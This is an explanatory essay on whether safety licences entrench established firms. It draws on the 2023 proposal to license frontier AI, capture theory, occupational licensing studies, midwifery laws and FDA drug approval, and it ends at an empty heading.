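# Do Safety Licences Protect Established Firms? Evidence from Other Industries and Its Bearing on Frontier AI

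## What is a safety licence, and how might it protect established firms?

A safety licence is permission that a public authority grants only after judging a product or practice safe. Without it, selling the product or practising the trade is illegal. Doctors, drug makers, aircraft builders and nuclear power stations, among others, need such permission. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, proposed something similar for artificial intelligence (AI) to a US Senate subcommittee (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He wanted a new agency to license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and revoke the licences of developers who broke safety standards. He also wanted tests that a model must pass before release, and audits by outside experts. He said the burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, not on start-ups or open-source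 projects.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, replied in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that licensing would leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models. They thought that malicious developers would ignore the rule and that falling training costs would make it ineffective within a few years. They wrote that the lobbying for licences could itself count as regulatory capture, which means steering a rule or regulator toward the industry's interest and away from the public's. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who testified beside Altman and favoured a safety review before release, also warned the senators that the requirements might become so burdensome that only big companies could meet them. Nobody in this dispute denies that a licence can hurt small firms. The open questions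 are how much it hurts them, how often, and what the public gets in return. Economists have studied the effects of licences in other industries, some of which have had them for decades.

### Kinds of rule

People in this debate use the word "licence" for several rules that work quite differently.

- A licence, strictly, is permission that a person or firm must hold before acting at all. Doctors are the familiar case. As Simmons (2018) notes, an American doctor faces more than a decade of training and rigorous exams before getting one.
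- Premarket approval attaches to the product. Each new product needs permission before it goes on sale, usually after tests. A company that already sells twenty medicines needs fresh approval for the twenty-first.
- Certification is a statement that a person or product meets a standard. It may be voluntary, like the certificate on a garage wall, and then an uncertified mechanic can still repair cars. The law may also require it. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, gives a cheerful example in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024): Tickle Me Elmo, a giggling toy, had to meet FCC criteria because it gave off a weak radio signal.
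- Registration puts a name on a list. A car owner tells the authority who owns the car, and the authority passes no judgement on the driving.
- A disclosure rule is a duty to publish or report information, with no permission needed to proceed. The panel on a cereal box is one. However much sugar it reveals, the cereal stays on the shelf.

Altman's proposal combined a licence for the developer, premarket approval for the model and a kind of certification by auditors. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, argues for licensing and describes a scheme with separate permissions for the data centre, the training of a model and its release. The differences matter to a newcomer because registration may take an afternoon, while premarket approval may take years.

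Critics also tend to confuse safety licensing with economic licensing, which limits the number of sellers. An authority that issues economic licences can refuse a safe airline or bank because it thinks the market does not need another, whereas any number of applicants may qualify for a safety licence. Radio licences are mostly economic, since two stations cannot use the same frequency in the same place. Wheeler's agency oversaw more than three million of them, and he concluded that they had come to protect the business interests of their holders. He calls any licence "an act of exclusion". His first-hand testimony deserves weight, but it largely reflects the scarcity of airwaves. The number of safe products has no such limit, and Wheeler himself remarks that AI algorithms are not scarce in the way that airwaves are. A safety licence can still act as a quota if examiners raise the pass mark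 whenever too many candidates apply.

### Routes to entrenchment

An incumbent is a firm already selling in a market when a government makes a rule or a rival tries to enter. Entry is the arrival of new firms, or of existing firms in a new product line. Entrenchment is a lasting advantage, often unintended, that a rule gives incumbents over entrants.

Fixed costs do not grow with sales, so they add more to the cost of each unit for a small firm. A $1 million safety test adds ten cents per unit for a firm that sells ten million units, but $100 per unit for a firm that sells ten thousand. Delay also tends to favour established firms. While the authority deliberates, an incumbent can keep selling its older product, but a start-up with a single product has salaries to pay and nothing to sell. Delay costs money even in a mature industry. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist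 George Stigler cited an estimate that federal reviews, with their paperwork and delay, made natural gas sold across state lines 5 to 6 percent more expensive than gas sold within a state.

Experience with the regulator adds to the advantage. A firm on its tenth application knows which tests the examiners trust and which objections they will raise. In a new field, the examiners may also know less than the firms do. Smith points out that industry and universities have expertise in machine learning that the US federal government lacks, so an AI regulator would presumably have to learn part of its job from the companies it supervises.

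Grandfathering exempts existing firms or products from a rule that newcomers must meet. Legislators often have a decent reason for it, since closing every existing clinic or factory on the day a law takes effect would be absurd. But any such clause raises entrants' relative costs, as Carrigan and Coglianese observe in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

Capture does involve intent, and Stigler's article is the classic statement of it, although he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there. He treated regulation as something industries acquire. Only the state can coerce, and an industry with enough influence can use that power to obtain subsidies, control the entry of rivals, hinder substitutes for its product, and fix prices. Stigler argued that an industry usually does not seek cash because newcomers would arrive to share a subsidy, whereas a barrier to entry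 keeps the gains with existing firms. By his figures, oil import quotas cost American consumers $5 billion a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have satisfied the industry just as well. Voters tolerate such arrangements because each of them loses little and has little reason to study the matter, while the industry has a great deal at stake.

His best examples come from economic licensing. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry into American air travel, had not admitted a new trunk airline since it was created in 1938. Federal control over deposit insurance had cut the rate of entry into commercial banking by 60 percent. In both cases the authorities could decide how many sellers a market needed, so the examples show little about a rule that any competent firm can satisfy.

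Stigler's statistical evidence was weaker than his theory. He found that American states in the early 1930s set stricter weight limits on trucks where railway hauls were short, which is where trucks competed hardest with trains. Carrigan and Coglianese reply that states with long hauls may just be thinly populated, so that a heavy truck endangers fewer people there. Stigler also studied when states began to license occupations, but he himself described those results as "not robust". Safety is a less plausible explanation for a rule in Texas and Louisiana, which limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railway stations and to 14,000 pounds if it served only one. It is hard to see why serving a second station would make a truck more dangerous to the road. It is fair to infer capture when a rule's terms depend on competition with established firms rather than on the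 hazard.

Capture does not explain everything either. ProMarket (2021) points out that industries have opposed too many new regulations for Stigler's theory to explain how regulation generally begins. The biggest firms also do not always win, because small firms have votes and sympathetic legislators too. Stigler reported that the original oil quotas gave the smallest refineries import rights equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, against 3.8 percent for the largest.

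*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains how a dominant firm with a fringe of small competitors can profit from a rule that raises its own costs. If the rule also raises the competitors' costs, they produce less and the market price goes up. The dominant firm gains if the price it can charge for its original output rises by more than its own average cost. Suppose a testing rule adds $1 to the dominant firm's cost per unit and $5 to its rivals', and the price rises by $3. The dominant firm then makes $2 more per unit, and its rivals make $2 less. Unlike a price war, this strategy requires no early losses, and it is profitable even if the rivals survive. It fails if buyers readily switch to some other product, because the dominant firm then has higher costs but cannot charge a higher price.

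*A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984) applies the idea to government rules and uses it to test why supporters wanted a rule. If the rule could not plausibly both raise rivals' costs and increase its supporters' profits, we can reject the theory that they wanted it for that purpose. If it could do both, the theory is still not proven. A rule may also help consumers while enriching some producers, so the fact that a company profits from a safety rule does not show that the rule is bad.

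### How approval can help newcomers

Approval can also help a new firm to sell. George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"* describes the underlying problem, using used cars as its example. Suppose half the sellers in a market offer a good product that costs $80 to make and is worth $100 to a buyer, and half offer a bad one that costs $20 and is worth $40. Buyers who cannot tell the two apart will pay no more than the average value, $70. At that price the good sellers lose $10 on every unit, so they leave. Buyers soon realise that only the bad product remains and will pay no more than $40. If an authority keeps the bad product off the market, buyers will pay up to $100, the good sellers will come back, and the market will grow in value.

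Hayne Leland extended this analysis to licensing in 1979. He showed that quality deteriorates quite generally in markets where buyers know less than sellers, and that a minimum standard raises welfare in some cases, though it is not usually the ideal remedy. Little-known firms arguably have the most to gain from licensing. If a start-up's product is as good as a famous manufacturer's, official approval can reassure buyers in place of the reputation the start-up lacks.

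Leland warned, consistent with Stigler's view, that a profession or industry that sets its own standard will probably set it too high. Later work has narrowed his argument further. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed that a minimum standard may or may not be desirable, but found that some of Leland's stronger conclusions depend on his assumptions about suppliers' opportunity costs (what they give up by supplying this market). *Regulation of charlatans in high skill professions* presents a model in which a minimum standard lowers overall welfare by reducing the supply of skill, while disclosure raises welfare. According to a summary by the blog Healthcare Economist, Leland himself accepted that certification would probably do better than licensing. Certification informs buyers but still lets them knowingly choose a cheap, uncertified option.

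That seems right for haircuts, but it is much less persuasive when a product can injure people who never bought it, since a certificate does not protect a family living downwind of a reactor. Leland's argument is about what buyers cannot see. Harm to bystanders is a separate reason to require permission, and it would remain even if every buyer were perfectly informed.

### A model of free entry

A simple textbook model gives a rough idea of how much a fixed cost can matter. In the model, N identical firms sell the same product. The price is a − Q, where a is the highest price any buyer would pay and Q is the total quantity sold. Each firm pays c for every unit it makes, plus a fixed cost F to be in the market, and chooses how much to sell while taking the other firms' sales as given.

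A firm that sells q units earns (a − c − Q) × q before its fixed cost. Its best choice of q equals the margin of price over unit cost, a − c − Q. Since the firms are identical, Q = N × q, and so

q = margin = (a − c)/(N + 1).

Profit before the fixed cost is margin times quantity, which is the square of that number. New firms keep arriving as long as the square exceeds F. Entry stops when the two are equal, which gives

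N = (a − c)/√F − 1, with a margin of √F.

If a − c and F are both 100, the market holds nine firms, each with a margin of 10. A safety rule that raises F to 400 cuts the number of firms to four, doubles the margin to 20, and reduces total sales from 90 units to 80.

The four surviving firms do not benefit from this in the model. Each earns 20 on each of its 20 units, or 400 in total, and spends all of it on the fixed cost. Buyers pay more and the market is more concentrated, but no firm has an advantage over an outsider, because every firm must pay the same fixed cost.

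Grandfathering changes the result and fully entrenches the established firms. Suppose the nine original firms still pay 100 while any newcomer must pay 400, and demand grows until a − c is 150. If newcomers also paid 100, five more firms would enter and keep the margin at 10. With grandfathering, no firm enters, the margin rises to 15, and each of the nine makes a profit of 125 after its fixed cost. A tenth firm would earn only about 186 before its fixed cost of 400, so it stays out until a − c reaches 220, more than double its starting value.

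The model's most important omission is safety. The extra 300 brings no benefit in the model, so a test that saves lives has the same effect as a pointless form. Suppose instead that approval makes each unit worth 20 more to every buyer, so that a − c rises from 100 to 120. Five of the nine firms now survive, and the price is still 10 higher than before the rule. But buyers pay 10 more for something they value at 20 more, and total sales rise from 90 to 100, so buyers are better off even though there are fewer firms and the price is higher. Even this version leaves out harm to bystanders, because demand reflects only the product's value to buyers. The model also omits delay and the invention of new products, and because its firms are identical, it cannot show which of the nine would leave when F rises for everyone.

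### What would count as evidence

A critic who wants to show entrenchment should therefore look at several outcomes together: whether fewer new firms entered after the rule, whether small firms left while large ones stayed and gained market share, whether prices rose by more than the cost of compliance, and what happened to deaths, injuries or defects. Any of these measures can mislead on its own. A fall in entry might mean that the rule kept out competent rivals, or that it kept out charlatans, as intended. Prices may rise because quality has risen. Without the safety figures, a researcher can measure a licence's economic drawbacks but can't tell whether it made anyone safer.

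All of this needs a comparison group, because markets change for reasons unrelated to any rule. The usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a rule with the change in a similar unaffected group. Suppose a state begins to license plumbers, and the number of new plumbing firms falls from 100 a year to 70. In a neighbouring state with no licence, the number falls from 100 to 90, perhaps because fewer people are building houses. The first state's fall is 30 and the neighbour's is 10, so the method attributes a fall of 20 firms a year to the licence.

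The estimate assumes that without the licence the two states would have moved in parallel. Researchers can check whether they did so before the licence took effect, but they can't observe what would have happened afterwards without it. The estimate will be wrong if plumbers respond by setting up across the border, because each of them then counts twice, as a loss to the first state and a gain to the second. It will also be wrong if firms rush to open before the rule takes effect. Stigler's study of truck limits has a more basic problem, because it compared states at a single moment, and those with strict limits may have differed from the others in many ways besides the influence of their railways.

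Concentration alone shows little about whether a licence protects established firms. An industry can have few firms because its technology is expensive, and a licence introduced later did not cause that. Altman told the senators that only a small number of companies would be able to train the most advanced models "just because of the resources required", at a time when the United States had no such licence. Counting firms can also miss a rule's effect. In the grandfathering example above, a researcher would have counted nine firms both before and after the rule, and missed the five that never entered.

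## What has licensing done to entry, prices and quality in occupations and local services?

About one in five employed Americans of working age holds an occupational licence. States differ in which jobs they license, so researchers can compare states that license a job with states that don't. Minnesota, for example, licenses dental assistants, while neighbouring Wisconsin does not.

### Fewer workers, higher wages

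The most ambitious study, Kleiner and Soltas's *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (2022), uses a government survey of 624,723 workers from 2015 to 2018 to calculate what share of each occupation in each state held a government licence. It compares each occupation with the same occupation in other states and with other occupations in the same state. It leaves out jobs that every state licenses, such as doctor and lawyer, because those offer no comparison.

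Licensing all workers in an occupation, rather than none, raised hourly wages by 15 percent and cut employment by 29 percent. People entered about 1.1 years later, and the number of workers aged 25 or under fell by 48 percent. Employment fell by half among the quarter of workers most likely to change occupation, and hardly at all among the half least likely to. This makes sense because a year of training is worthwhile only for someone who plans to stay in the occupation.

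The wage result is more robust than the employment result. When Kleiner and Soltas tried other comparisons, the wage effect stayed between 12 and 17 percent, but the fall in employment ranged from 8 to 32 percent, and the lowest estimate was not statistically significant. Blair and Chung (2018), in *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?*, compared workers near state borders, where the local economy is similar on both sides but the licensing law differs. They found that licensing reduced the supply of workers by 17 to 27 percent, with a weaker effect on Black workers than on white workers. A loss of around a fifth is a fair reading of the two studies together.

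Licences also keep out people who have qualified elsewhere. In a research brief on the same work, Blair and Chung cite an estimate that state-specific licences reduce workers' moves between states by 36 percent. National licences have no such effect.

### Was the work better?

Having fewer workers might be worthwhile if those who remained did better work. Researchers can't inspect every job, so Kleiner and Soltas infer the value of licensing from what customers spend.

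Kleiner and Soltas estimate that the improvement in work under licensing is worth 80 percent of the price rise to customers. Suppose customers buy 100 hours of a service at $20 an hour, and a licence raises the price to $23. Under Kleiner and Soltas's main assumption about how readily customers switch to other services, they would cut back to about 66 hours if they saw no improvement in the work. If the improvement were worth exactly the price rise to them, they would buy 87 hours and still spend $2,000 in all. If they actually buy 82 hours, the improvement is worth about 80 percent of the price rise. The estimate is uncertain, because other plausible assumptions about switching give anything from 23 to 92 percent.

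Similar reasoning applies to workers. If higher wages fully made up for the required training, people would not avoid the occupation. The estimates imply that higher wages cover only about 60 percent of its cost. Altogether, licensing destroys about 12 percent of the value that workers and customers get from trade in the occupation. Workers bear 70 percent of the loss and customers bear the rest.

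Practitioners often support licensing even though workers lose most from it. Kleiner and Soltas point to grandfathering as an explanation. Where a law includes it, people already in the trade get the higher wage without the extra year of training.

This method can only count benefits that customers notice and care about. It leaves out harm to third parties, such as people walking past a building site. Kleiner and Soltas calculate that the benefit to third parties would have to be about as large as the benefit to customers for licensing to break even. They find that implausible for the occupations they studied, though they admit there is little evidence either way.

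They also found that customers value licensing more in occupations that more states license. If that trend continues beyond their data, a licence adds nothing to the value of work that no state licenses, and about 50 percent to the value of work that every state licenses. A 50 percent gain would be enough to justify the licence. This is an extrapolation, but it is a reason not to use results about opticians to argue against licensing surgeons.

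### What customers look at

Section 1 suggested that official approval might help a newcomer who has no reputation. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) tests something close to this, using data on more than a million requests to an American website for home-improvement jobs. A customer describes a job and several professionals quote a price. The customer also sees each professional's reviews and, in some cases, a badge confirming a licence.

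The website displayed the badge only after checking the professional's documents, typically about six days after receiving them, and the length of the delay was effectively random. The researchers could therefore compare the same professional, with the same licence, before and after customers could see the badge. The badge made no detectable difference to the chance of being hired, but a professional's first review raised that chance immediately. In a separate national survey of people who had recently bought such services, fewer than 1 percent put licensing among their top three reasons for choosing someone, and only 61 percent were sure that the person they hired was licensed.

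So on this website, reviews gave customers the assurance of quality that a licence provides in Leland's argument. The result may not hold where reviews are scarce. In the version published in 2024, Farronato and colleagues report some evidence that customers treat licences and reviews as substitutes.

Customers might also ignore the badge because they assume the law already excludes incompetent providers. Farronato and colleagues therefore scored each state's rules for each occupation by the strictness of their education, training and other requirements, and compared similar jobs under strict and lenient rules. Jobs under stricter rules received fewer quotes and had higher prices, but customers did not give better ratings and were no more likely to use the website again. Research described in the Cato Institute's *Does Occupational Licensing Reduce Value Creation on Digital Platforms?* also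 found that licensing led to fewer matches between customers and providers.

This evidence is good on prices and satisfaction but rather poor on safety, because homeowners can't rate things they can't see, such as the wiring behind a wall. The researchers warn that their measures would probably miss hidden or long-term dangers, harm to people other than the customer, and mistakes that are very rare but very serious.

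Earlier research on quality is not much more favourable to licensing. Farronato and colleagues list studies of electricians, contractors, dentists, accountants and physicians in which stricter requirements had no effect on quality or made it worse. Stricter requirements for teachers did improve quality, but mainly in high-income areas. Most of this research, however, compares a strict licence with a less strict one, and a fourth year of training might add very little even if the first month saved lives.

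### Midwives

For that reason, *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) examines a case where there had been no licence at all. In the early twentieth century, about 700 American mothers died for every 100,000 live births. Puerperal fever, an infection that birth attendants could carry on their hands and clothes, caused nearly half of the deaths. Most women gave birth at home with a single attendant, either a doctor or a midwife, and in most states anyone could work as a midwife.

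The researchers collected death records from 1900 to 1940. In 18 states they had figures from before and after midwives needed a licence, and they compared the change in maternal deaths there with the change in other states over the same years. Licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7 to 8 percent. Midwives attended only about 40 percent of births before the First World War, so if all the improvement was among their patients, those women's risk fell by roughly 18 percent.

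The evidence does not support several other explanations for the fall. Maternal deaths were not already dropping faster in states that were about to pass a law. If doctors and midwives everywhere had been learning about hygiene, other deaths from sepsis and tetanus should have fallen at the same time, and they did not. The laws also did not coincide with a shift to hospital births, or with a rise in the vague causes of death that attendants sometimes recorded to hide a maternal death. City records show a similar fall of 6.7 percent after adjusting for each city's own trend. The evidence on infant deaths is weaker because there were many other campaigns to save infants at the same time.

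Midwifery licences were often easy to get. Mississippi set no exam, and its officials judged applicants on their character, cleanliness, intelligence and reputation for calling a doctor when a birth went wrong. In eight of the 18 states, basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer was enough. Even these light requirements cut maternal deaths by about 5 percent. States that required graduation from a midwifery school appear to have reduced deaths more, but the difference could be due to chance.

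There is no sign that the laws reduced the number of professional midwives. But the census largely missed the relatives and neighbours who helped at a birth or two each year, so nobody knows how many of them stopped.

The politics of these laws partly fit Stigler's account of regulation. Doctors competed with midwives for patients and campaigned against them, and some wanted to abolish midwifery altogether. Many midwives were Black or foreign-born and had little political influence to resist. Studies from the time also found higher death rates among mothers attended by doctors than among those attended by trained midwives. The laws the doctors obtained still saved lives, even though the doctors may have been protecting their own business.

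A licence can even bring providers into a market. Kiser (2024), in *Provider Choice, Home Births, and Health Outcomes*, used data on births from 1989 to 2021 to study American states that began to license midwives without nursing qualifications. Home births rose by 20 to 30 percent, presumably because the licence gave these midwives a clearer right to work. A licence's effect on entry therefore depends partly on what the law allowed before.

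### Child care in richer and poorer areas

Regulation can raise average quality without benefiting everyone equally. *The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care* (Hotz and Xiao, 2011) followed American child care centres as states changed their rules, including the minimum number of staff per infant and the minimum education for a centre's director. Tighter regulation reduced the number of centres, especially in lower-income areas, and raised the quality of care, especially in higher-income areas.

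Suppose a state used to require one adult for every six infants and now requires one for every four. A centre with twelve infants must employ three people instead of two. Parents in a wealthy suburb may pay the higher fee, but those in a poor district may be unable to, so the centre may close or never open. An earlier version of the study, *The Impact of Minimum Quality Standards on Firm Entry* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006), found that stricter staffing ratios deterred new centres.

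Only nine states changed their staffing ratios during the ten years of the study, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the results don't fully support either side of the licensing debate, because the rule improved care but some of the families it was supposed to protect lost their local centre. If those families turned to cheaper and worse care, their children may have been less safe than before.

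### Boards of practitioners

In Stigler's theory, an industry has to win influence over its regulator. Practitioners run many American licensing boards, so they have that influence from the start. Legislators have a sensible reason for this arrangement, since dentists, for example, are good judges of dentistry. But the dentists on a board may also decide what counts as dentistry, and they and their colleagues gain customers when the board shuts out rivals.

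The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015). The board consisted of six dentists, one dental hygienist and one consumer, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners* (2015). After people who were not dentists began selling teeth whitening, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering them and the makers of whitening products to stop, as Horty Springer's *N.C. State Bd. of Dental Exam’rs v. F.T.C. (Summary)* records. The board argued that whitening was dentistry and that unlicensed dentistry was a crime.

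The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, ordered the board to stop acting against the whiteners. The board replied that it was part of the state government and therefore exempt from that law. The Supreme Court ruled against the board by six votes to three, holding that a board controlled by people active in the market it regulates is exempt only if the state actively supervises it. Troutman's *The State Action Doctrine* reports that Justice Samuel Alito dissented because the board was a state agency, which in his view was enough to exempt it.

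The Court did not decide whether whitening by non-dentists was safe, and Doyle (2015), in *Supreme Court says ‘open wide’ to North Carolina teeth-whitening business*, notes that the ruling did not itself strike down the state's whitening rules. One case also cannot show how often boards behave this way. The dentists may sincerely have believed that whitening needed a dentist. That is part of the difficulty, because a board can protect its members' income even when it intends only to protect the public.

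### When did a licence improve safety?

The midwifery laws had several advantages that most occupational licences lack. They addressed a harm that was both common and fatal. A pregnant woman could not see bacteria on a midwife's hands, and an untrained midwife who attended one or two births a year had little track record. The requirements also targeted the cause of death directly, because officials wanted midwives to keep their hands clean and call the doctor early.

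In home improvement, by contrast, bad work is usually annoying rather than fatal, and customers can see much of it and tell other people. The licensing requirements are often only loosely related to the danger. Most states require cosmetologists to train for at least 1,500 hours, according to Kleiner and Soltas, but the last thousand hours probably prevent few injuries.

No study has varied these conditions one at a time, so this explanation is an inference from a few cases. Severe harm does not seem to be enough for licensing to raise quality. The requirement also has to change the behaviour that causes the harm. Physicians' mistakes can kill, but Farronato and colleagues list physicians among the occupations where stricter licensing failed to raise quality.

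All of this is weak evidence about licensing large firms. A plumber's licence takes one person's time to earn, and a company with a hundred plumbers needs a hundred licences. The burden grows with the business, so a large company gets little of the advantage that a fixed cost would give it. A plumber also qualifies only once, without the repeated delays of premarket approval.

The occupational studies mostly measure employment, and a fall in employment doesn't show whether big firms gained market share from small ones. The child care studies are more relevant because the rules apply to businesses, but the cost of meeting a staffing ratio rises with the number of children. Only the education requirement for directors resembles a fixed cost. The possible harm also differs in scale, since a company's defective product can injure everyone who buys it, whereas a careless midwife endangered only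 the few mothers she attended.

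## Did drug approval drive out small firms, and did it make drugs safer?

Drug approval is closer than a plumber's licence to what Altman proposed for AI, and testing a single drug can cost millions of dollars.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new drug may go on sale. A company first tests a compound in the laboratory and on animals, then sends the FDA a plan for testing it on people. Trials usually start with a few volunteers and end with large studies comparing the drug with a placebo or an older treatment. The company then submits the results, and FDA reviewers judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

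American companies have had to show that new drugs are safe since 1938. Congress made the system much stricter in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe and elsewhere, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), list the main changes. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The FDA gained control over human trials and advertising claims. Congress also ended a rule that let a drug go on sale automatically if the FDA did not object within 60 days. Research on the 1962 amendments therefore measures the effect of tightening an existing licence.

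### Fewer new drugs

Companies introduced 233 new drugs in the United States from 1957 to 1961, 93 from 1962 to 1966, and 76 from 1967 to 1971. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman attributed the entire fall to the amendments.

Peltzman estimated how many drugs would have appeared without the new law. As Grabowski and colleagues explain, he used figures from 1948 to 1962 to work out how the number of new drugs followed demand, which he measured by such things as prescriptions and spending on doctors. He then put later demand figures into the same formula. If the formula predicted, for example, 40 new drugs for a year in which only 15 appeared, his method would attribute the missing 25 to the law.

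Few of the missing drugs seem to have been useless ones, whose loss would have mattered little. Peltzman checked the ratings of three groups of medical experts, which suggested that fewer than 10 percent of new drugs were ineffective, both before the new test arrived in 1962 and after it.

The weakness of his method is that it attributes to the law the effects of everything that changed after 1962 except demand. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, argued that the industry had already made the easier discoveries, and pointed out that new drugs had become rarer in Britain, France and Germany too. The economist Stanley Lebergott thought thalidomide had frightened companies and doctors so badly that new drugs would have declined even if "the entire FDA staff had gone fishing" for a couple of years.

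Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain to separate these explanations. A shortage of good ideas should have affected both countries, and thalidomide had harmed British families too. Britain introduced a safety review in 1963 but did not require formal proof that a drug worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about threefold in Britain and about sixfold in the United States. If regulation caused none of the British fall, the American rules account for the remaining factor of two in the American fall.

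The researchers found a similar effect in a fuller statistical analysis, in which the amendments multiplied the average cost of a new drug by 1.8 to 2.3 and accounted for more than a third of the total cost increase over the decade. This may be an underestimate, since Britain's rules were also tightening and British companies wanted to sell in America. On the other hand, the researchers had only two years of British figures from before 1962. A rough doubling is plausible, but Peltzman's claim that the law explained the whole decline is too strong.

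Counting new drugs also gives a cure for a fatal disease the same weight as a tenth antihistamine. In *Do Important Drugs Reach the Market Sooner?*, Dranove and Meltzer (1994) found that the more important a drug was, the faster companies developed it and the FDA approved it. They concluded that earlier research had probably overstated the harm from delay.

### Which firms lost

The number of companies that introduced at least one new drug fell from 51 in 1957–61 to 23 in 1967–71, according to Grabowski and Vernon's *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (1977). The number of new drugs fell even faster, so the drop in companies doesn't by itself show that small firms were driven out. A better measure is how sales of new drugs were divided among companies. The four largest companies' share of early sales of new drugs rose from 24 to 49 percent, although their share of all drug sales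 stayed at about 26 percent.

Large firms had an advantage partly because a multinational could sell a drug abroad while it waited for FDA approval. By 1972–74, about two-thirds of the American discoveries that went on sale in Britain either reached American patients later or had not reached them. A small firm with no foreign business could license its drug overseas, but it had to find a partner and share the proceeds.

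*Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas 1990) again used Britain as the control and estimated the effect separately for companies with large and small research budgets. Smaller American firms suffered "devastating" losses of research productivity. The largest firms' losses were moderate, and the sales they gained from reduced competition more than made up for them. Salop and Scheffman described this outcome in theory, where a rule raises every firm's costs but still leaves the biggest firms better off.

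Thomas's result is good evidence that the law entrenched large firms, if British trends are a fair guide to how both small and large American firms would have fared without it. It is not evidence that the large firms wanted the law or influenced the FDA.

### How an honest regulator can favour big firms

*Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) presents a mathematical model of drug approval in which no company has any political influence and all of them make equally good products. Large and long-established firms still get their drugs approved sooner. Deducing the purpose of a regulation from its effects, as Stigler advised economists to do, can therefore lead to the wrong conclusion.

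The model begins with an agency that does not know how dangerous a new drug is. It starts with a guess based on other drugs and revises the guess as trial results arrive. The results are noisy, since a safe drug can have a run of bad luck. After a review lasting t months, the agency's remaining uncertainty about the danger is

S(t) = 1 / (1/s + t/σ²),

where s is its uncertainty at the start and σ² is the amount of noise in the results.

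The agency cares about its reputation. If it approves a drug that kills people, the public will blame it, and in the model even a quick recall can't undo the damage. But patients want treatment and complain to politicians, so it can't delay forever. At each moment it compares the benefit of approving now with the value of learning more. It approves the drug only when the estimated danger falls to a certain limit, which is stricter while the agency is still uncertain.

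Carpenter then supposes that part of a drug's danger comes from the company, because some companies test and manufacture more carefully than others. The agency learns about a company from each application, so s is smaller for a company it knows well. In a simplified version, the agency approves a promising drug once S falls to 0.5, and σ² is 10. The review then takes 10 months for a familiar company with an s of 1 and 15 months for an unknown company with an s of 2, even though the two drugs are equally safe. Up to a point, a familiar company can have a worse safety record than the newcomer and still get a faster decision.

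The first company to treat a disease also has an advantage in getting approval. Carpenter assumes that patients whose drug works stop pressing the agency to approve others. Suppose 100,000 people have a disease and the first drug cures 60 percent of them. A second drug that also cures 60 percent would help only 24,000 of the remaining 40,000, so the agency faces less pressure to approve it quickly. Carpenter shows that early entrants can keep this advantage even when later drugs are somewhat better. He argues that large companies tend to benefit because they can often afford to enter a new field first.

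An advantage for incumbents therefore neither proves capture nor rules it out. In the model, a company with political influence gains even more from being first. The model takes the supply of applications as given, whereas real companies decide what to develop partly by how strict they expect the agency to be. Even if the regulator isn't captured, a start-up can run out of money during a review that lasts more than a year.

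### Whose drugs get approved sooner?

In *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) tested these ideas on 766 drugs that companies submitted between 1979 and 2000. After 15 months, the FDA had approved more than 40 percent of the largest companies' applications but only 15 percent of small companies'. Companies with six more past applications had reviews about three months shorter. Familiarity and early entry together explained up to 70 percent of the big firms' advantage.

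The study found no consistent sign that political influence mattered. Its measures of influence included a company's lobbying budget, its age and whether it was American. The lobbying figures came from 1997 and 1998 but stood in for the whole period, so they could have missed influence in earlier years. Past applications are also an imperfect measure of the regulator's familiarity with a company, because experienced companies probably write better applications too. Newcomers wait longer whether the cause is the regulator's unfamiliarity with them or their weaker applications.

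Olson (1997), in *Firm Characteristics and the Speed of FDA Approval*, found that between 1990 and 1992 the FDA reviewed drugs faster for companies that spent heavily on research, and also for companies with a narrower range of business. Large, diversified companies therefore did not have every advantage. Olson's explanation is that reviewers treat a company's characteristics as clues to the quality of its application.

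*Arbiter of science* (2012), a study of reviewers' trust in companies, also suggests that fear of error matters. It covers 839 drugs that the FDA approved between 1990 and 2004. Companies with high scientific standing got faster approval, and the effect grew after a major drug withdrawal elsewhere in the industry. However, standing in unrelated fields helped more than standing in the relevant one, which is hard to explain if reviewers used standing only to judge the drug under review.

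There is also good evidence that early entrants win approval faster. Zucker (2010), in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, examined 1,080 drugs submitted from 1950 to 2006 and found that review times rose with each new entrant to a disease market. The pattern seemed to depend on the disease rather than the company, which fits pressure from patients better than regulatory capture. Older drugs may also slow the approval of later rivals by giving reviewers a standard to hold them to. UT Austin's *Old drug standards delay new drug approvals* (2020) describes research by Francisco Polidoro on 291 drugs. More than half took over 20 months to win approval when the FDA had more information about existing treatments, compared with 20 percent when it had less.

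These studies mostly measure how long companies wait for approval after they apply. They miss small firms that never started developing a drug because they couldn't afford the trials, so they may understate the effect on entry.

### Old drugs and new monopolies

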